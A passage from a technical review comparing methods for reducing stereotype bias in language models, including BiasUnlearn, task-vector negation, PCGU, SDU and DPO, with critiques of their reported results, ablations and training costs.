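All 16 category scores are within 5 points of 50, the balanced score. Gender is the furthest from balance on Llama3-8B and GPT-2 Large, but the remaining bias is small compared with Llama3-8B's starting gender score of 75.29. In the same comparison, *BiasEdit* brought the overall scores within about 5 points of 50, but it lowered LMS by 13.56 points on Mistral-7B and 26.07 on Llama3-8B.

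Liu and colleagues' ICAT values for the two larger models do not match the models' SS and LMS. The formula gives 90.7 for Mistral-7B and 90.5 for Llama3-8B, but the paper reports 91.71 and 89.09.

LMS may also make the method look slightly too good. The KL penalty needs text unrelated to stereotypes, and the obvious source is the unrelated option in each StereoSet item. If Liu and colleagues used those options, training kept the probabilities of the unrelated sentences steady while raising those of the anti-stereotypes, which directly protects LMS.

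Tests outside StereoSet therefore matter. Liu and colleagues also applied BiasUnlearn to the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. Mistral's overall SS fell from about 65 to 49.18, and Llama's from about 66 to 48.42. They then tested the models on six language tasks, such as judging sentiment and grammar, with 200 examples each. No F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell by more than 0.03. On MT-Bench, where another model scores conversations out of 10, Mistral went from 6.60 to 6.49 and Llama from 7.83 to 7.68. This is reasonable evidence against serious damage, although 200 examples per task are too few to detect small losses.

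### Removing one part at a time

Liu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large with individual parts of the method removed. They compared the versions after 1,000 steps.

| Version | SS | LMS |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 64.26 | 92.49 |
| Full method | 53.73 | 92.95 |
| Without the retention loss | 47.56 | 57.72 |
| Without the KL penalty | 43.14 | 88.22 |
| Without anti-stereotypes in the forget set | 44.72 | 86.84 |

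Retention does the most to keep the model working. Without it, LMS drops close to the level of random choice, so the SS of 47.56 does not show that the model is fair. NPO can therefore still ruin a model if nothing offsets the loss of the words and sentence patterns that stereotypes share with other text.

Zhang and colleagues similarly found on *TOFU* that increasing the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and the model's other abilities. They suggest that the retain loss preserves general sentence patterns, so NPO can remove the specific content.

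Liu and colleagues report that without retention, the forgetting loss began to grow at around step 100 and reached more than twenty times its initial size. This is puzzling, because the NPO loss cannot go below zero and gets smaller as the forget set becomes less probable. Growth on that scale would mean that the stereotypes had become far more probable, or that the graph shows something other than the published formula.

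The other two ablations show that unlearning can reverse the bias. When either the KL penalty or the mixed forget set was removed, SS fell well below 50 and LMS fell 4 to 6 points from its untrained value. It makes sense that both parts slow the fall in SS, because the mixed forget set weakens the push on the gaps, and a penalty for changing predictions on any text resists changes to the weights that all texts share.

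In Liu and colleagues' figures, SS fell further without the KL penalty than without the mixed forget set. They write the opposite, and cite it as evidence that mixing helps prevent reversal. That conclusion still has some support, because removing the mixed set took SS from above 50 to below 50.

The paper does not report an ablation of swapping or early stopping, the two controls that respond directly to the score, or state whether swapping was active in these runs. If it was, it failed to keep the score near 50 once another part of the method was removed. If it wasn't, the full method's 53.73 came from the loss alone and is not evidence about swapping. Either way, the experiment does not show how much swapping, BiasUnlearn's most distinctive feature, contributes to its stability.

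### Whether the method needs tuning

Liu and colleagues claim that BiasUnlearn needs no hyperparameter tuning, and the same loss weights and batch sizes did work on four models with 355 million to 8 billion parameters.

But the method has more settings than either SFT or DPO. The user must choose the three loss weights, the two batch sizes, the learning rate, β, the share of anti-stereotypes in the forget set, how often to check the score and when to stop. The learning rate was 0.00005 for the GPT-2 models and 0.00002 for the larger ones. The appendix's list of settings omits β. Work on *TOFU* suggests that good weights depend on the task, since Zhang and colleagues used a retain weight of 5 to forget half the data and 12 to forget 90% of it.

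The score also depends on which saved version of the model is evaluated. GPT-2 Large had an overall SS of 53.73 at step 1,000, but the version that Liu and colleagues reported in their main results scored 50.62, about 3 points closer to balance.

Swapping and stopping both rely on 50 monitoring pairs per category. Every check uses the same pairs, so repeated checks do not reduce the standard error of about 7 points. If the 50 gender pairs happen to score 7 points lower than gender pairs in general, swapping will hold those 50 pairs at balance and leave gender as a whole at about 57. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would require about 280 monitoring pairs per category, which for religion is more than half of the items outside the test set.

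The stopping rule is also stricter than 50 pairs can support. If the score is a simple percentage, each pair counts for 2 percentage points, so to be less than 2 points from balance a model must prefer the stereotype in exactly 25 of 50 pairs, in all four categories at once. Averaging over target terms, as StereoSet does, would allow values in between. Even then, small changes in a few pairs can make a model meet the rule at one check and miss it at the next.

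CrowS-Pairs should have been the independent test. BiasUnlearn's 12 scores on it, for three categories on four models, all fell between 47.17 and 52.96, close to the balanced score of 50. But Liu and colleagues used separate saved versions of the models for this test, and they describe no CrowS-Pairs monitoring items that could have guided the choice. If they chose the versions by CrowS-Pairs score, results near 50 show only that training passed through balance at some point.

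The religion scores fit that explanation. With 105 pairs, a perfectly balanced model would typically score about 4 points away from 50 by chance. BiasUnlearn's four religion scores were an average of 1.6 points away. That could be luck, especially with so few scores, but larger gaps would be more likely if the versions had been chosen without looking at the test.

### WarBias: the same approach on new stereotypes

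In November 2026, Makovska and colleagues independently tested BiasUnlearn with WarBias, their dataset about veterans and internally displaced people. They compared it with WGA+KL, which combines a weighted form of gradient ascent with a KL penalty. They trained six models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, including Lapa and two versions of MamayLM, which are Google's Gemma 3 models adapted to Ukrainian.

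Each combination of model, method, group and language had its own adapter (a set of LoRA matrices), 48 in total. The forget set contained the stereotypes, and the retain material was counter-stereotypes and neutral sentences about the same group.

SS fell in 46 of the 48 adapters, and the two exceptions were WGA+KL adapters for Qwen3-8B. The fall was statistically significant in 35 adapters, 20 of which used BiasUnlearn. WarBias keeps training and test claims separate, so these falls indicate that unlearning carried over to new stereotypes.

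Most Ukrainian adapters overshot balance, though, with SS falling to between 20 and 35. According to the published changes, 35 of the 48 adapters ended further from 50 than they had started, including 20 of the 24 trained with BiasUnlearn. The table shows some of the Ukrainian results. Its last two columns come from a question-answering test in which a model must choose between two people, where 50 again means balance.

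| Model and group | SS before | SS after BiasUnlearn | SS after WGA+KL | Stereotypical answers before (%) | Stereotypical answers after BiasUnlearn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, veterans | 77.5 | 26.6 | 58.1 | 40.9 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, displaced people | 75.9 | 74.5 | 70.0 | 41.9 | 41.1 |
| MamayLM-12B, veterans | 68.7 | 22.9 | 35.0 | 39.3 | 40.6 |
| MamayLM-12B, displaced people | 66.1 | 23.5 | 57.9 | 44.4 | 41.1 |
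| MamayLM-27B, displaced people | 54.3 | 16.4 | 36.7 | 45.8 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, displaced people | 41.1 | 27.3 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 42.5 |

Averaged over each method's 24 adapters, SS fell by 22 points with BiasUnlearn and 12 with WGA+KL. One likely reason for the difference is that BiasUnlearn lowers the probability of stereotypes and raises the probability of counter-stereotypes, whereas WGA+KL as described has no term that raises the probability of counter-stereotypes. Individual scores are rough because each group's test set covers only seven clusters of related claims.

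These results do not directly contradict Liu and colleagues', because the controls were probably different. Makovska and colleagues do not mention swapping, early stopping or anti-stereotypes in the forget set. They could have used their 152 development triplets per language for monitoring, but they do not say they did. They also gave the KL penalty a weight of 1 instead of 0.2, wrote it with the original model first, and used a batch size of 1.

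The scores suggest that swapping was not active. In Ukrainian, Llama-3.1-8B already favoured the counter-stereotypes about displaced people, with an SS of 41.1. A rule that swaps the sets when the score is below 50 should have acted at the first check, yet BiasUnlearn lowered the score further, to 27.3.

Swapping could also have failed because it used the wrong score. Before the correction for sentence length and wording, the models gave the stereotype a higher total probability in 78 to 94% of triplets. Monitoring with those uncorrected probabilities would have shown a strong stereotypical bias even in a balanced model. Anyone who uses swapping therefore needs to monitor with the same scoring method as the final test, and to measure each category before training starts. A category already below 50 should not start with its stereotypes in the forget set.

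WarBias is thus good evidence that the core of the method, a forgetting loss with retention and a KL penalty, does not settle at 50 by itself, but it does not test the complete method.

### What happened to the answers in WarBias

Makovska and colleagues also gave the trained models multiple-choice questions in BBQ's format, with "not enough information" as the correct answer to the ambiguous ones. In one scenario, two tenants return rented flats, and the question is who damaged the furniture.

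The large changes in SS hardly affected these answers. On the ambiguous questions, the bias score, which runs from −1 to 1, changed by at most 0.07 in 46 of the 48 adapters, and accuracy changed by at most 6 percentage points. For MamayLM-12B and displaced people in Ukrainian, SS fell by 42.6 points, while the bias score went from 0.03 to 0.02 and accuracy from 90% to 88%. On questions where the text identified the person, accuracy stayed the same in 47 adapters and fell by one point in the other, so unlearning had not made the models refuse to name anyone.

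Both exceptions on the ambiguous questions involved Llama-3.1-8B and veterans in Ukrainian. Before training, this model correctly chose "not enough information" only 33% of the time. That rose to 48% with BiasUnlearn and 61% with WGA+KL. BiasUnlearn also brought the model's bias score closer to zero, from −0.36 to −0.16. The negative starting score means the model tended to go against the stereotype when it named someone.

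Many of the other models already chose "not enough information" on 80 to 97% of ambiguous questions, so they had little room to improve. Makovska and colleagues therefore removed that option and made the models choose a person. The share of stereotypical answers still changed by no more than 5.6 percentage points in any adapter, and not always in the expected direction. Gemma-3-12B had the largest fall in SS, from 77.5 to 26.6 for veterans in Ukrainian, but its share of stereotypical answers rose from 40.9% to 45.1%. With only 40 ambiguous questions per group and language, a rise that small could be chance, but a change as large as the 51-point fall in SS would have been hard to miss.

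## Unlearning by changing the weights directly

BiasUnlearn trains a model step by step with a forgetting loss. Other unlearning methods work out which change to the weights would reduce the bias and then apply it directly. The simplest, task-vector negation, makes a copy of the model more biased and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

### How task-vector negation works

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for several kinds of unwanted behaviour. For stereotypes, it has three steps.

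1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on stereotypical sentences with ordinary SFT.
2. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. The result, the task vector, has one number for each weight.
3. Multiply the task vector by a scaling factor, λ, and subtract it from the original weights.

As a formula,

new weights = original weights − λ × (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.62, its entry in the task vector is 0.12. Subtracting λ times this entry from the original weight gives 0.44 at λ = 0.5 and 0.38 at λ = 1.

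The method assumes that the model responds roughly linearly to changes in its weights. If one change widens a gap by 1, the opposite change should narrow it by about 1. This assumption is reasonable for small changes, but less so as λ grows.

If fine-tuning on stereotypes widens every gap in the ten-pair example by 1.3 and the response is exactly linear, subtracting λ times the vector lowers every gap by 1.3 × λ.

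| λ | Fall in every gap | SS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 30 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 30 |

All six models come from one training run. Someone who finds that λ = 0.8 reverses the bias can return to 0.6 with a single subtraction and test again. DPO has no such setting, because β is part of the loss and changing it means retraining the model.

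One could, however, scale down DPO's weight change in much the same way. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with weights partway between those of two others often score better on overall measures of human preference than either original. Being able to adjust the strength afterwards may therefore be a smaller advantage over DPO than it first appears.

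Negation is also more stable than gradient ascent, because SFT slows down on its own and λ then limits how far the original model moves. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from the original model's 4.8% to 0.8%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent removed all toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion. A random vector of the same size changed almost nothing, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

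Toxicity is an easier target than stereotypes because less of it is always better, so there is no balance point to pass.

### Task vectors made from StereoSet

*Bias Vector* (Shirafuji, 2024) applied negation to three masked language models, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides. The average score improved by 0.177 on SEAT, which tests how closely a model's internal representations link groups with attributes. The abstract reports no loss on GLUE, a set of language tasks. But *An Empirical Survey of Model Merging Algorithms for Social Bias Mitigation* (Shirafuji, Saito and Kimura, 2025) describes the same GLUE results as an average drop of 3%, with a fall of more than 50% on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences.

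Such a loss is plausible because fine-tuning on stereotypes also raises the probability that the copy assigns to short, simple English sentences like those in StereoSet. Subtracting the vector lowers that probability in the original model. The subtraction probably makes the anti-stereotypes less likely too, since Hong and colleagues found that training on one text can raise the probability of its rejected counterpart.

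One possible remedy is to fine-tune a second copy on the anti-stereotypes and use the difference between the two copies as the vector. Much of what the two sets of sentences share should then cancel out, as it does in DPO. Ilharco and colleagues combined task vectors in a similar way to transfer skills between datasets, but did not test this on stereotypes.

The 2025 survey tested negation on 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Shirafuji and colleagues made each vector from StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank stereotypes. They then compared seven ways of combining the original model with a "bias-inverted" one, which is the original minus the full vector. The simplest, a weighted average, is the same as negation with λ equal to the inverted model's share of the average, apart from a step that equalises the size of the two models' weights.

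With most of the seven methods, bias fell roughly linearly as that weight rose from 0 to 0.5, which supports the linear assumption over this range. But three of the more complex methods sometimes moved the BBQ score past zero, making the models favour anti-stereotypes. The methods that reduced bias most also did the most damage to reading comprehension and to commonsense and causal reasoning. Shirafuji and colleagues got the best compromise from SLERP, which moves the model's parameters along an arc instead of a straight line, at moderate weights.

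### Partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning

Negation changes every weight that fine-tuning changed, whereas partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU) tries to change only the weights most closely tied to a bias. Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023) developed it for masked models in *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, using 240 sentence pairs about occupations. In one pair, a professor could not attend a talk because "he" or "she" was preparing for the keynote.

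For each pair, PCGU calculates two gradients, one for each pronoun. Each gradient is the direction of weight change that raises that pronoun's probability fastest. PCGU then splits the weight matrices into blocks, usually single rows, and compares the two gradients within each block by their cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

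If a block of two weights has gradients of (3, 4) for "he" and (4, 3) for "she", their similarity is 0.96, so changing the block tends to raise or lower the probability of both words together. The block probably handles something the words share, such as grammar. If the gradients are (3, 4) and (−4, −3), the similarity is −0.96, and a change that makes one word more probable tends to make the other less probable. PCGU updates only the k blocks with the lowest similarity, in the direction that lowers the probability of the word a biased model would favour.

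The table shows Yu and colleagues' StereoSet results for two models, with all scores as percentages.

| Model | SS before | SS, selected rows | SS, all weights | LMS before | LMS, selected rows | LMS, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased) | 56.9 | 53.4 | 51.3 | 87.3 | 83.7 | 59.6 |
| RoBERTa | 62.5 | 57.0 | 54.2 | 91.7 | 83.9 | 68.3 |

For BERT, the method updated only 3,000 of about 114,000 rows of weights. Updating all the weights brought the stereotype score (SS) closer to 50 but left BERT little better than chance at recognising meaningful sentences. Updating only the selected rows avoided most of that damage, although RoBERTa still lost almost 8 points on the language modelling score (LMS).

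PCGU's update doesn't stop at balance either. Yu and colleagues chose the epoch with the best validation score. They also tried a version that, at each step, made whichever word the model currently favoured less likely and the other more likely. This resembles BiasUnlearn's swapping, but it works on single pairs instead of whole categories. The change should have pushed every pair towards balance, yet BERT's SS ended at 57.8, slightly worse than before training.

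### DPO, task vectors and PCGU on the same models

*Can Machine Unlearning Reduce Social Bias in Language Models?* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods with DPO on Llama-2 7B and three sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models. The results predate BiasUnlearn and the models are several generations old, but the results cover more kinds of damage than the three-way test on Llama3-8B.

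For DPO, they used 2,123 of StereoSet's two-sentence items, with the anti-stereotype as the preferred text. They made one task vector from the stereotypes in the same items and a larger one from 14,872 texts. Of these, 4,229 came from StereoSet and 10,643 were toxic online comments that attacked people's identities or were sexually explicit.

They measured bias with RedditBias, which contains sentences about contrasting groups. A t-test compares the model's perplexity on the two sets of sentences. A larger t-value is stronger evidence of a difference, and values above about 2 usually count as statistically significant. The table also gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, average accuracy on commonsense questions and the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

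| Model and measure | Before | DPO | Task vector, 14,872 texts | Task vector, 2,123 texts | PCGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, bias | 2.18 | 2.05 | 2.12 | 2.17 | 2.30 |
| OPT 1.3B, perplexity | 16.41 | 18.44 | 16.93 | 16.47 | 16.44 |
| OPT 1.3B, commonsense | 46.06 | 44.44 | 44.96 | 45.57 | 46.03 |
| OPT 1.3B, TriviaQA | 16.66 | 13.09 | 15.35 | 16.33 | 16.68 |
| OPT 2.7B, bias | 3.44 | 2.32 | 2.05 | 2.62 | 3.68 |
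| OPT 2.7B, perplexity | 14.32 | 16.46 | 15.53 | 14.87 | 14.61 |
| OPT 2.7B, commonsense | 48.89 | 45.23 | 45.06 | 46.68 | 48.50 |
| OPT 2.7B, TriviaQA | 23.72 | 18.10 | 19.46 | 20.34 | 22.93 |
| OPT 6.7B, bias | 3.18 | 1.82 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.31 |
| OPT 6.7B, perplexity | 12.29 | 14.28 | 13.14 | 12.31 | 12.32 |
| OPT 6.7B, commonsense | 52.62 | 48.53 | 49.56 | 52.11 | 52.60 |
| OPT 6.7B, TriviaQA | 34.43 | 22.80 | 29.41 | 33.61 | 34.64 |
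| Llama-2 7B, bias | 7.17 | 5.17 | 5.34 | 6.01 | 1.14 |
| Llama-2 7B, perplexity | 8.79 | 8.88 | 9.47 | 9.24 | 10.49 |
| Llama-2 7B, commonsense | 59.23 | 56.91 | 51.05 | 54.53 | 58.37 |
| Llama-2 7B, TriviaQA | 61.96 | 60.90 | 55.83 | 58.37 | 48.98 |

DPO performed better than the task vector in Dige and colleagues' results, although they rate the two as comparable and the task vector as easier to adjust. On Llama-2, DPO did better than the larger task vector on all four measures, with about a seventh of the data. When both methods used the same 2,123 items, DPO reduced bias more on every model. Among the OPT models, the smaller task vector clearly reduced bias only on the 2.7B.

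The larger vector may also have done better than the smaller one because of the kind of text it was trained on, not just the amount. More than 70% of its training data were online comments, which probably resemble RedditBias more than StereoSet does.

However, DPO did more damage on OPT. OPT 6.7B lost about a third of its correct TriviaQA answers, and perplexity rose by 12 to 16% on the three sizes. The task vector preserved more of OPT 6.7B's knowledge but left its bias almost unchanged. Its best result was on OPT 2.7B, where it reduced bias more than DPO with a smaller rise in perplexity.

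Dige and colleagues did not tune the methods equally. They chose λ and k separately for each model after testing how several values affected bias and perplexity, but they ran DPO for 200 steps at one learning rate and otherwise used default settings. A shorter run or a different β might have damaged OPT less.

The bias measure is an absolute t-value, so it does not show which group a model favours. A fall from 7.17 to 1.14 could mean that the bias shrank or that it slightly reversed. A t-value also falls when perplexity varies more from sentence to sentence, so a damaged model could get a lower t-value without treating the groups more equally.

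### Why the lowest bias score belongs to a broken model

PCGU's 1.14 on Llama-2 is by far the largest reduction in the study, and damage to the model is a likely reason. Models such as Llama-2 read from left to right, so they cannot use the words after a blank to choose a pronoun. Dige and colleagues therefore used BBQ questions with the two people labelled A and B, and compared the gradients for the two letters.

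The score of 1.14 comes from k = 30%. At that setting, Llama-2 continued a sentence about where Sikhs live with "19" and then a long string of Bs and As. The training had changed how likely the model was to output those two letters on any subject. Dige and colleagues used k = 20% for their main example of text generated after PCGU, because the text was incoherent at higher values.

Perplexity rose by 19%, which was only a weak warning. Commonsense accuracy fell by less than one point, probably because those tests compare the probabilities of given answers and don't require the model to write. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which requires a written answer, fell by 13 points and was almost zero at k = 40%.

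It is also unclear what the update did. The paper says it raised the probability of the answer that goes against the stereotype, but the formula in the appendix lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer. A preprint of the study, *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024), also describes lowering the stereotypical answer's probability and gives almost identical task scores for PCGU.

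The preprint measured bias with CrowS-Pairs instead of RedditBias, and on that test both unlearning methods reduced bias on all four models. With the task vector, Llama-2's score fell from 66.7 to 58.8 and OPT 6.7B's from 68.1 to 63.6. The later paper also used different task vectors and some different values of k, so the choice of test may explain only part of the difference between their results.

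### Choosing λ for each vector

The two versions of the study also show why a value of λ does not carry over from one task vector to another. In the preprint, Dige and colleagues made Llama-2's vector with 1,500 training steps. In the later paper, they trained for up to ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss. The table gives Llama-2's TriviaQA accuracy for each vector.

| λ | 14,872 texts, 1,500 steps | 2,123 texts, up to 10 epochs | 14,872 texts, up to 10 epochs |
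|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.96 | 61.96 | 61.96 |
| 0.2 | 62.99 | 62.44 | 62.39 |
| 0.4 | 62.62 | 60.91 | 60.57 |
| 0.6 | 61.76 | 58.37 | 55.83 |
| 0.8 | 60.27 | 54.57 | 44.55 |
| 1 | 57.31 | 49.83 | 17.82 |

At λ = 1, the model lost about 5 points in one case and 44 in the other, although both used the same 14,872 texts. More training probably moved the copy further from the original and so made the vector longer. The damage also grows faster than λ, so a good result at 0.4 does not mean that 0.8 will be acceptable.

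The vector must also affect the bias for a larger λ to help. On Llama-2, bias fell steadily as λ rose, but on OPT 1.3B and 6.7B, the larger vector hardly changed the t-value at any λ, so raising λ would only have added damage.

### Selective Disentanglement Unlearning

Selective Disentanglement Unlearning (SDU) is a later attempt to change only the weights most tied to bias. Liu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that designed BiasUnlearn, present the three-stage method in *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning*.

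1. **Find the weights.** Fine-tune a separate copy of the model, called a shadow model, on biased answers. In selected layers, mark the weights with unusually large gradients. Then flip a random share of the marks, so that some marked weights become unmarked and the reverse.
2. **Calculate the correction.** Fine-tune the original model on fair answers. Compare its internal activations on the biased and fair data, and calculate the weight changes that would bring the first closer to the second.
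3. **Apply it.** Add those changes to the marked weights only.

The team used separate BBQ questions for training and testing. The table shows overall BBQ accuracy and the average score on six tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Method | Mistral-7B: BBQ | Mistral-7B: reasoning | Mixtral-8x7B: BBQ | Mixtral-8x7B: reasoning | Llama3-8B: BBQ | Llama3-8B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.33 | 52.61 | 45.29 | 62.15 | 45.18 | 59.77 |
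| SFT on fair answers | 83.35 | 50.53 | 90.13 | 59.13 | 86.79 | 57.65 |
| Gradient ascent | 89.18 | 35.06 | 91.27 | 45.08 | 89.77 | 45.93 |
| Task vector | 54.39 | 47.57 | 69.45 | 56.24 | 70.37 | 52.62 |
| SDU | 90.94 | 50.93 | 94.51 | 59.83 | 89.93 | 58.99 |

SDU gave all three models their highest BBQ accuracy and reduced their reasoning ability only slightly. But plain SFT on fair answers achieved most of the gain, and SDU includes such training in its second stage. SDU's accuracy was higher than plain SFT's by 7.6 points on Mistral-7B, 4.4 on Mixtral and 3.1 on Llama3-8B.

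The paper's headline figures look larger because their baselines are weaker. The 14.7% improvement in fairness is relative to a variant of gradient ascent, and the improvement over SFT is 9.1%. The 62.6% improvement in reasoning is relative to plain gradient ascent, but the published averages for Mistral-7B give about 45%.

Training on thousands of similar questions probably also helped Mistral-7B with the BBQ format, so some of its gain may have little to do with bias. Before training, it answered only 43% of the unambiguous questions correctly, although the text contained the answer.

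The random flips also make it doubtful that SDU is as selective as its name suggests. On Mistral-7B, flipping 15% of the marks worked best, raising BBQ accuracy from 86.26% to 90.94%. If the first stage had marked 5% of the weights, about three-quarters of those marked after the flips would be random choices. The paper does not give the share marked in the first stage, but unless it was large, many of the weights SDU changed had no special connection to bias.

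The task vector did badly here, perhaps because subtracting biased answers gives a model no information about the correct ones. It also reversed the bias on Mistral-7B. On a scale where 0 is balanced, the score went from 5.60% to −7.56%. SDU reversed the bias less, to −3.86%.

### When to change the weights directly

Task-vector negation is most useful when the right strength is unknown in advance or may change later. Its training also needs no anti-stereotypes, which are hard to write well, although the monitoring pairs still need them.

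Using a separate vector and λ for each category could also help when categories start at different distances from balance. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors from different image tasks were nearly at right angles and could be added with little interference. Vectors from different StereoSet categories would probably overlap more because the sentences share a style, so the λ values would need to be tested together.

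A forgetting loss is the better choice when anti-stereotypes are available and keeping the model's other abilities matters most, because a retain set and a KL penalty can counter damage during training. Plain negation lacks this protection. For questions with known answers, SFT on those answers is the sensible first step, and SDU is worth using only if it outperforms SFT by enough to justify training a shadow model. PCGU is hard to recommend for models that generate text, and Dige and colleagues needed about six hours per epoch to run it on Llama-2.

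A model damaged by any of these methods may still get a good bias score, so someone needs to read its answers. Repeated tokens are the clearest sign of failure. In the SDU study, the model trained with gradient ascent produced "Grandfffff" and "IDKKKKKKKK", although its BBQ accuracy was close to SDU's. Drifting off topic is an earlier sign. At λ = 1, Llama-2 continued the sentence about Sikh communities with details of the 1911 census of England and Wales.

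One can check each value of λ or k by generating answers to the same ordinary prompts and measuring perplexity and accuracy on a test with written answers. If perplexity or accuracy worsens sharply, the previous value is safer, even if SS has not yet reached 50.

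## Training time, memory and the settings to tune

Task-vector negation allows several strengths to be tried after a single training run, while SFT, DPO and BiasUnlearn need more training for each new setting. Tuning these three methods therefore takes the compute for one run times the number of runs, plus the compute for measuring bias along the way.

### The cost of one training step

In the forward pass of a training step, the model calculates the probability of a text. The backward pass then calculates how to change the weights, and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. If a forward pass on one sentence takes 1 unit of computation, training on that sentence takes about 3.

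| Method | Sentences in the step | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | One pair | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| DPO | One pair | 2 × 3, plus 2 for the reference model | 8 |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | One pair | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| BiasUnlearn | 4 to forget, 28 to retain | 4 × (3 + 1) + 28 × 3 | 100, plus the KL penalty |

BiasUnlearn's figure is high only because its batch has 32 sentences. With 16 pairs (also 32 sentences), a step takes 96 units with SFT and 128 with DPO.

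The KL penalty needs a training pass and a reference pass on each unrelated text, which together take 4 units. Liu and colleagues do not say how many of these texts they used per step. Four texts would add 16 units per step, while 32 would add 128 and more than double the total.

Storing DPO's reference probabilities takes little space, since each sentence needs only one number. It saves no computation if training goes through the data once, because the reference model must still process each pair once to produce the numbers. Over 20 passes through the data, it reduces the total computation per pair from 160 units to 122. The KL penalty is harder to prepare in advance because it compares the probabilities of every possible next token, about 128,000 in Llama 3.

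### What LoRA saves

Training all the weights of a model takes much more memory than running it. In a common setup, each weight needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and the running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. A model with eight billion weights therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results of each pass. A separate reference model adds another 16 gigabytes.

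With LoRA, switching off the added matrices gives the reference model, so the 16 gigabytes for a separate copy aren't needed. This doesn't save time, because the reference pass still has to run. The gradients and running averages also take less memory, since only the small added matrices need them.

LoRA also lowers the unit counts. About half of a normal backward pass goes into calculating gradients for the weights, and frozen weights don't need any. The backward pass therefore takes about 1 unit instead of 2, which brings SFT on a pair to about 4 units, DPO to 6 and a BiasUnlearn step to 68 plus the KL penalty. With LoRA, DPO needs about half as many units again as SFT, compared with a third more without it.

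All these figures are approximate. Longer sentences need more computation, and very short ones often leave a GPU partly idle. Some software saves memory by repeating parts of the forward pass during the backward pass, which adds at most 1 unit per sentence.

The hardware in published studies reflects the difference in memory. Xu and colleagues ran SFT and DPO with LoRA on two 48-gigabyte GPUs, but used eight 80-gigabyte GPUs to make task vectors by training all the weights. Task vectors can also be made with LoRA, as Dige and colleagues did. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) trained all the weights to unlearn stereotypes, and used two 80-gigabyte GPUs for Llama-3.1 and one each for the smaller Gemma-2 and Phi-3.

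### Reported training budgets

The table converts several published runs into units but does not apply the reduction for LoRA. The totals are rough because some studies trained on single sentences and others on longer answers.

| Study | Method | Amount of training | Learning rate | Estimated units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dige and colleagues | DPO | 200 steps of 16 pairs | 0.00005 | 26,000 |
| Allam | DPO and variants | 5 passes over about 1,100 pairs | 0.000001 | 44,000 |
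| Reddy and colleagues | IPO | 3 passes over 20,999 pairs | 0.000001 | 504,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | SFT on anti-stereotypes | 20 passes over 8,497 texts | 0.000008 | 510,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | DPO | 20 passes over 8,497 pairs | 0.000008 | 1,360,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | BiasUnlearn | A few hundred steps of 32 sentences | 0.00002 to 0.00005 | 30,000 for 300 steps, plus the KL penalty |
| Dige and colleagues | PCGU on Llama-2 | 3 passes over 15,678 pairs | 0.0002 | 282,000 |

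The DPO budgets differ by a factor of about 50, as do the learning rates for DPO and IPO, so there are no standard settings. Xu and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes for SFT and DPO, but by this count DPO required nearly three times as much computation because each of its examples contains two texts and needs a reference model.

Liu and colleagues used four A100 GPUs and describe BiasUnlearn as efficient because it finishes within a few hundred steps. In 300 steps, it would process only 1,200 stereotypical sentences, less than a tenth of the training set. If results on the test set are still close to balance, training on the remaining sentences may add little. DPO might also need only a fraction of the data.

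PCGU was much slower. Dige and colleagues needed about six hours per epoch for Llama-2 7B on two A100s, so the three epochs they chose would take about 18 hours. They tested five values of k, the share of weight blocks to update. If each value needed a full run, testing all five took about 90 hours for one model, not counting the manual search for a learning rate, batch size and number of epochs.

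### How long the methods take on a clock

A search of debiasing research since 2025 found no study that timed SFT, DPO and unlearning on the same model, data and hardware. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) lists how many hours five debiasing methods took on BERT, but none of the five is DPO or unlearning.

The closest comparison is about facts rather than stereotypes. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA on RTX 4090 GPUs to train models to forget what they knew about famous people. They reported roughly how long it took to make one model forget one person.

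| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| SFT on refusals to answer | 2 |
| Gradient ascent | 8 |
| SFT on passages with invented facts | 10 |
| NPO | 15 |
| DPO, with invented passages preferred | 30 |
| DPO, with refusals preferred | 37 |

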